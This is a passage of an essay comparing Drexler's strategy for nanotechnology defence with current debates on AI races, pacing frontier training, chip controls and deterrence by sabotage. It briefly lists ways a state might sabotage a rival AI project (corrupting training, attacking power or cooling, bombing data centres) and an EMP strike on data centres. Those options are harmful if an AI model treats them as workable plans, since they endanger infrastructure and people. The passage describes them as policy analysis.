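Freitas and Merkle replied, much as Drexler had, that blocking the research would mainly hold back responsible groups. By late 2003 Joy had come partway towards their view. He said that since the technologies would not stop on their own, people should do "whatever we can to give the good guys a head start".

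### Changing the order of inventions

Drexler had wanted selective delay to give defence a head start. Bostrom named the principle differential technological development in 2002. He wanted to speed up beneficial technologies, especially those that reduce the hazards of other technologies. He reasoned that governments probably cannot keep a commercially valuable technology from ever arriving, but may be able to change what arrives first. For nanotechnology, he wanted defences in place before many independent powers had the means to attack. He cited *Engines of Creation* for the term "active shield" when he described the threat, but not when he defined differential technological development.

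The principle can be hard to apply, as the nanotechnology example shows. A shield needs assemblers, so nobody can hold back assemblers until the shield is ready. Governments could at most delay the spread of unrestricted assemblers, which again raises the problems of theft, secrecy and independent development.

*Differential Technology Development* (2022), by Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues, developed the principle further by distinguishing technologies that make another technology safer, technologies that defend against its harms, and low-risk substitutes for it, as clean energy is for fossil fuels. In this scheme, a counter that stops a replicator after a few copies is a safety technology, an active shield is a defence, and the desktop factory that Drexler favoured by 2004 is a substitute. The substitute looks like the best of the three because it provides the goods without replicators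 and does not have to defeat an attack, but it does not protect against anyone who builds replicators anyway.

Drexler made a different argument about timing in his 1990 afterword to *Engines of Creation*. He wrote that serious development should start soon, because serious public debate would begin only when the work did. If the work began while the supporting technology was still poor, progress would be slower and people would have more time to consider the consequences.

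The extra time helps only if people use it to prepare. Slow progress also gives rivals longer to catch up, which shrinks the lead that Drexler's case for shields depends on. An early start could also make the first weapon arrive sooner, even if the whole process takes longer.

Bostrom was more interested in speed. He wanted superintelligence to arrive before advanced nanotechnology, partly because it would make nanotechnology advance much faster and so shorten the period between dangerous replicators and adequate defences. He acknowledged that superintelligence was also dangerous, but thought people would have to face those dangers eventually. The two views are compatible if progress is slow before the first assembler and fast afterwards, but it is hard to see who could control the pace in this way.

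In *My techno-optimism* (2023), Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, proposed a broader programme centred on defence, which he called "d/acc", for defensive acceleration. He favoured defences such as vaccines, cleaner indoor air and secure software, which protect people without putting a central authority in charge. Buterin hoped that good enough defences would remove the need for the dominant force that Drexler expected to build the shield.

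But Buterin did not think defence would always arrive in time. In *d/acc: one year later* (2025), he proposed a way to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for a year or two if advanced AI became too dangerous. This emergency measure was meant to give humanity more time to prepare, which is close to the role Drexler gave to delay.

### What software security shows so far

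Computer security is probably the closest thing in 2026 to Drexler's contest between automated attackers and defenders. Both sides use AI and can test new ideas within hours.

Work on new attacks can help both attackers and defenders. Freitas and Merkle cite the journalist Clive Thompson, who reported in 2004 that skilled virus writers published their code but did not set the viruses loose. Some sent each new virus straight to antivirus companies, so that the companies could program their software to recognise it. Those who did release viruses were often teenagers or students who had downloaded them and barely understood how they worked. Replicator designs from Drexler's contest might well spread in the same way.

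After finding a flaw, people also have to check the report, write a fix that breaks nothing else and get users to install it. Faster design helps with only part of that work, which is a reason to doubt that a million years of engineering could fit into one year.

Even a finished fix does nothing for people who have not installed it. The WannaCry worm of May 2017 spread through a flaw in Windows for which Microsoft had issued a fix two months earlier, but many of the victims had not installed it. Inventing defences before weapons achieves very little if the defences are not deployed, so differential development has to include deployment.

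Mathematical proof gives defenders the most reason for optimism. Programmers can write a proof that software has a specific security property, and a computer can check every step. Experts spent about 20 person-years verifying one operating-system kernel, seL4. AI that writes such proofs could greatly reduce that effort. A proof can rule out attacks that nobody has thought of yet, which is what Drexler wanted from a shield. But it covers only the properties that someone has specified. For example, a proof that a program cannot crash with a memory error would not show that it keeps passwords secret.

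Programmers can rewrite a program until they can prove it secure, and they can usually recover if an insecure program is attacked. The builders of a shield against replicators would have to protect living things as they are, and might not get a second attempt if the shield failed.

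## Should democracies lead, and can they do so without provoking war?

Drexler expected the leading force to build the shields and hold off its rivals in the meantime, so it mattered a great deal who led. He would not accept an oppressive state as leader, since it might discard its people once machines could do their work. He wanted an alliance of democracies, though he did not think democracies were especially virtuous. In Chapter 12 of *Engines of Creation*, he wrote that they could already blast continents and imprison or kill their own citizens, and that people could live with this because such governments were "fairly tame and stable". He hoped that free speech, due process and the rule of law would restrain the new powers too.

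Those restraints may partly depend on the state needing people. Soldiers and officials can refuse orders, and taxpayers can resist. Drexler saw clearly what would happen to a dictatorship that no longer needed its people, but he worried less about a democracy in the same position.

### Racing in secret, keeping level or working together

The most direct way to lead would be an all-out secret effort. Drexler expected the secret to leak, because the work would involve too many people for too many years. Soviet analysts who discovered a hidden military programme would fear a subtle but decisive weapon, and their leaders might attack while they still could.

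Drexler thought a balance of power was too much to hope for. During the Cold War, a country could fall several years behind in technology and still keep a rough military balance. But if a lag of one day could be fatal, rivals would have to stay within hours of each other.

Democracies might avoid provoking war by developing the technology jointly with their rivals. Drexler thought this was more practical than it sounds. In arms control, each side tries to hinder the other and has reasons to twist the wording, while engineers on a joint project share a goal and can communicate through mathematics and diagrams. The United States and the Soviet Union had already flown a joint space mission in the mid-1970s. Since verifying a treaty would require constant inspection anyway, full cooperation might not be much more intrusive.

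But equal strength does not make either side safe. Drexler compared the result to two gunmen with their weapons drawn, each able to remove the threat by shooting first. Joint development without shields would leave both sides armed but undefended, and it would not protect against other countries, hobbyists or accidents.

### The two-part strategy

Drexler therefore proposed that the democracies should lead openly and try to reassure everyone else. First, they should keep a lead "comfortable enough for us to proceed with caution", because people who think they are losing a race may panic. They would use the time to develop shields and build trustworthy institutions for managing the breakthroughs. He thought the democracies together were already the leading force in 1986, and were ahead in software and biotechnology.

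The second part concerned hostile powers. The democracies would keep the initiative while posing as little threat as possible. Their institutions should be as open as their work allowed, and have "great built-in inertia regarding their objectives", so that opponents could have some confidence in them. They should also offer the Soviet Union a role. If it accepted, it would have a public stake in the project's success, and even a refused offer would provide some reassurance.

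Drexler thought the plan could probably work without Soviet cooperation. If the democracies were strong when the breakthroughs approached, and did not threaten any government's control over its own territory, their opponents would presumably see no advantage in attacking.

### A missile shield for both sides

Drexler applied the idea of protecting without threatening to the missile defences that the Reagan administration wanted to build. Almost any system that can destroy missiles in flight can also destroy an opponent's defences, or stop the opponent from putting any into space. He suggested an automated system that would detect a launch, assess whether it looked like an attempted first strike, and fire only at massive flights of missiles. It could even be built without the ability to tell whose missiles they were. No general would have day-to-day command of it, and it would obstruct whichever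 side attacked, as a sea or a mountain range does.

The rule about massive flights favours retaliation over a first strike, a useful consequence that Drexler did not spell out. Suppose the shield ignores any flight of fewer than 500 missiles and destroys half of any larger one. An attacker who launches 1,000 gets 500 through. If the victim has 200 left, it can fire them all without setting off the shield. An attacker could stay below the threshold by launching in smaller groups, but that would give the victim more time to respond.

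Rivals would need to be sure that the system worked as promised. The democracies could build it alone and let other countries inspect the key designs, components and production steps, or the two sides could build it jointly. Either way, its builders would not want to give away their technology. In his notes, Drexler distinguished four levels of knowledge about a device:

1. what it cannot do
2. what it can do
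3. what it is
4. how to make it

Drexler used a plastic box to illustrate four levels of knowledge about a device. A quick look might convince you that it cannot fly or shoot bullets. A demonstration could show that it works as a cordless telephone, and tracing its circuits would tell you what it is and what its limits are. You still might not know how to make one, which is the fourth level. Partners in a joint shield would mainly need the first two levels, with a limited amount of the third and none of the fourth.

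This is a good answer to the worry that inspection means handing over secrets. But the first level is easy only for simple objects. The limits of a computer-controlled laser depend on its software, which the owner might change after the inspectors leave. Tests can show that a general-purpose AI system has some ability, but it is much harder to show that it lacks one.

### Can a leader hold rivals back without threatening them?

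A more serious problem with Drexler's strategy is that his two chapters describe the leading force inconsistently. In Chapter 11, it is likely to acquire "a temporary but overwhelming military advantage" and likely to use its strength to stop opponents from catching up if the outcome of an arms race is in doubt, but in Chapter 12 it must not threaten any government's control over its own territory.

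Drexler admits in his notes to Chapter 12 that even a minimal occupation of a rival's territory, controlling only its research laboratories, would take "a degree of coercion roughly equivalent to conquest". But he could not easily give up on holding rivals back, because his case for shields assumed that attackers would have only what they could gather in secret.

Perhaps a leader with a large enough advantage could finish its shields quickly and then leave other countries alone. It might also offer wealth and protection to countries that accepted inspection. But the Soviet Union would have had to decide whether to trust such promises before the breakthrough, while it could still attack. A Soviet planner who read both chapters would have had good reason to prepare for the more threatening leader described in Chapter 11.

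Mark Gubrud of the University of Maryland examined this danger in *Nanotechnology and International Security*, a paper for a 1997 Foresight Institute conference. He used two ideas from Cold War strategy. An arms race is unstable if pulling ahead brings a significant advantage, and a crisis is unstable if moving first does. He argued that self-copying factories would make both arms races and crises unstable.

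If the factories double in number every 15 minutes, a country that starts half an hour late faces four times as many weapons as it has, and one that starts an hour late faces 16 times as many. Gubrud thought even a few-to-one advantage might be enough for a first strike to succeed. The race would slow when each side ran short of materials and energy, perhaps within a day, and a latecomer with similar resources could then catch up. The leader would therefore have only hours to use its advantage.

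Crises would be most dangerous in the oceans and in space, where opposing forces would mingle. As the number of weapons grew, each would be closer to its nearest target and could hit it sooner. An attacker who struck everywhere at once would gain an advantage, because the victim's order to fire back could travel no faster than light.

Gubrud doubted that any country would gain the decisive lead Drexler expected. The research was spread across the world, and developing assemblers a few years early would be very expensive. Nuclear weapons would deter attack for some time yet, and elected politicians would probably be unwilling to start an unprovoked war, even against a large power that had lost its nuclear weapons. Rivals would still fear such a lead, which Gubrud considered the most compelling reason to expect an arms race. The democracies' lead might therefore frighten other countries without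 being large enough to control them.

Drexler's remedy was for countries to agree on limits while they were at peace, starting with a ban on weapons in orbit. He thought monitors could detect a large build-up of weapons, or of the facilities needed to make them, even if they could not find every small device. That seems right for early factories that need special equipment, but it is less convincing for the advanced ones he also described, which would build their own facilities and could produce an arsenal in a day. Ultimately he wanted a single international security system, with countries keeping their own local laws.

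Gubrud added that advanced AI might cause similar problems even if assemblers never worked. Human workers get tired, make mistakes and sometimes resist being sent to war, which has limited the pace of arms races. A fully automated military industry would remove that limit.

### The democratic lead in AI

The closest modern version of Drexler's strategy comes from Dario Amodei. In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, he proposed that a coalition of democracies gain a clear advantage in powerful AI, even a temporary one, by expanding quickly and denying adversaries advanced chips and the equipment to make them. The coalition would use military superiority to apply pressure and offer a share of AI's benefits to attract more countries. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), he again opposed selling advanced chips to China and argued that democracies should not use AI for mass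 surveillance or propaganda against their own citizens.

Chip controls are a milder way to stop opponents from catching up, since they require no army, but they are still hard to present as reassuring. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) agreed that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but asked how China would react if America gained the overwhelming advantage that Amodei wants. He also asked how a small lead in AI models would become military domination when manufacturing, energy, logistics and alliances matter too. If AI became powerful enough to outweigh these, he saw no reason to assume that the United States would still control it.

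In November 2026, Amodei gave an example of how a leader might use its lead when he announced, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), that Anthropic had delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, until January, mainly to improve the model's alignment and protect it from theft. StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, quoted Amodei's explanation that the delay was substantial because American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Six weeks is about an eighth to a quarter of such a lead.

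Six weeks is still very little compared with the many years of slowdown that Lifland, who writes for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, thinks are needed to make the risk very small. The delay may still be worthwhile if it makes the model harder to steal, since theft could eliminate a lead overnight.

Anthropic also promised to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for its own AI research. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) used the AI Futures Project's model to estimate that such a wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days, and that the 60-day wait Amodei recommends for AI companies would delay it by about four months. The effect is modest because researchers would continue working with the best model already in use. Amodei had hoped pacing might provide an extra year or two.

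The United States may have room for more delay. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, estimated that it has about nine times China's AI computing power, and argued that this matters more than a few months of research. As AI takes over more of the research, a country with more chips can run more AI researchers and more experiments. Parrack acknowledged that this advantage might not hold if China pools its chips while American companies keep theirs separate, or if export controls fail.

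Amodei's case for caution also relies on holding China back. According to *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Amodei argued that the American advantage leaves room for reasonable precautions and that there are other ways to restrain China, and he backed three bills, including one on chip security. This is a less violent form of Drexler's dilemma, because China has reason to resent the measures that make the American lead comfortable.

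### Companies in the lead

Drexler expected governments to control the leading force, but in 2026 private companies build the most capable AI models. Amodei wrote that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so a company that slows down may lose its place to another American company long before China catches up. Every company in the democracies can therefore feel that it is about to lose, even when the democracies are comfortably ahead.

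Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed with Amodei that commercial competition makes the dangers worse, but questioned whether the industry should be allowed to regulate itself. He pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei called for a slowdown. Drexler wanted institutions with effective checks and balances that were open to public scrutiny, and a company's promise to restrain itself does not provide such institutions. Such a promise would also do little to reassure China, since the American government could change the law or take over the technology.

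### Sabotage as a deterrent

Drexler feared that rivals would attack a secret project. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang expected rivals to attack an open project as well, and thought this threat could help keep the peace. Hendrycks is an AI safety researcher, Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Wang ran the data company Scale AI at the time.

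They were arguing against a proposed American "Manhattan Project" to build superintelligence and gain a monopoly on power. Satellites could easily spot the site, and many of the top researchers it needed would be Chinese nationals. China would act before the project succeeded. It could spy on the developers, secretly corrupt the training, attack the cooling or power systems, or, as a last resort, bomb the data centre.

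The United States could do the same to a Chinese project. Hendrycks and colleagues called this situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If both governments expect sabotage, neither should think it worthwhile to race for dominance. The standoff is meant to gain time for inspection agreements, not to last for decades.

Drexler wanted to protect both sides from attack, whereas Hendrycks and colleagues want data centres to remain vulnerable. They cite the 1972 treaty in which the superpowers limited missile defences for fear of upsetting nuclear deterrence, and recommend similar understandings not to fortify AI sites. A government might fairly ask why it should leave its most valuable industry exposed, especially if it has no plans for dominance.

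The threat of sabotage may also be less stable than the nuclear threat. A missile launch is unmistakable, but progress towards superintelligence is gradual, and two governments may disagree about when it has gone too far. Hendrycks and colleagues note that training runs often behave unpredictably, which helps saboteurs avoid detection. This unpredictability could also lead a government to mistake an ordinary fault for an attack. They suggest making the stages of escalation clear in advance and placing data centres far from cities.

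Drexler's attempt to reassure rivals faces a further difficulty. Open, stable institutions might convince China that the United States does not intend to attack it, but they would not show that the United States could control a superintelligence. China would therefore have a reason to sabotage an American project it considered well-meaning but reckless.

Inspection could let each government check what the other was building before deciding whether to interfere. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that AI inspectors could examine code on site and report only whether a facility was creating a dangerous new model. Both governments would have to trust the inspector. The proposal is close to Drexler's idea of learning what a device can and cannot do without learning how to make it.

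### What Drexler came to think

By May 2025, Drexler was warning against relying on victory at all. *Don't Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race* (Drexler, 2025) argued that no country can be confident of winning, because nobody knows which research methods will succeed, how AI will perform in war or what a rival has already stolen. Drexler cited Volt Typhoon, a Chinese hacking operation that had been inside critical American infrastructure for years before its discovery in 2023.

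Drexler thought that ending the uncertainty could be even more dangerous. A country that became sure it was losing might consider its survival at stake and turn to nuclear weapons. It might, for instance, explode one high above the sea near its rival's coast. The electromagnetic pulse could wreck data centres hundreds of kilometres away without directly killing anyone, and the attacker might gamble that its rival would only respond in kind. In 1986 Drexler had feared an attack on a secret programme, but he now thought any programme that looked likely to win could provoke one.

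Drexler also hoped that abundance would make winning less attractive. In *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, he argued that if AI could increase the world's resources a thousandfold, reaching that abundance safely would matter much more than whether one got 50 or 90 per cent of it. His argument assumes logarithmic utility, meaning that each doubling of wealth is worth the same amount.

Suppose a country has half the world's resources today. If it keeps half of a total that grows a thousandfold, it gains ln 1,000, or about 6.9 units of utility. If it takes 90 per cent instead, it gains about 7.5. If failure would merely leave the country where it started, gambling on the larger share makes sense only if the chance of success is above 92 per cent. If failure means nuclear war, the chance has to be higher still.

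That is a strong argument against gambling for wealth, but governments also compete because they are afraid. Drexler acknowledged that abundance does not solve the problem of security. To address it, he proposed defensive systems on an enormous scale and "structured transparency", inspections that reveal agreed facts while protecting other secrets. He no longer needed defence to be cheaper or easier than attack, because countries with enough productive capacity could build defensive systems that far outnumbered anyone's offensive ones, and verification could stop others from building more weapons in response.

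Much of this comes from *Engines of Creation* (1986), including the ideas of defences that do not threaten anyone and verification that does not reveal how a system works. Drexler still thought it unrealistic to ask governments to stop competing immediately, but he no longer made security depend on the democracies keeping the lead. He accepted that one side might eventually become able to dominate the other and treated this as a danger, whereas in Chapter 11 it had made the shields feasible. In *AI-Driven Strategic Transformation*, he advised looking for a safer option whenever a plan depends on subduing a major nuclear power.

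This removes most of the conflict between Drexler's two chapters, but secure borders protect oppressive governments as well as democratic ones. An agreement between great powers that leaves each in charge at home does little for the people he feared a state might discard.

He proposed a "late pivot", in which governments keep competing for now while analysts prepare plans for cooperation. When the risks became too obvious to ignore, leaders would have those plans ready. AI would help them negotiate, then help design and build the defences quickly.

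The timing looks difficult. Drexler expected provably secure software to come first, then better verification, then a huge increase in productive capacity, and finally large-scale defences, which depend on all the rest. Rivals would therefore have to get through a period in which AI had improved their weapons but could not yet protect either side. The pivot has to come late enough that the defences can be built, but before either side is convinced it has won or lost.
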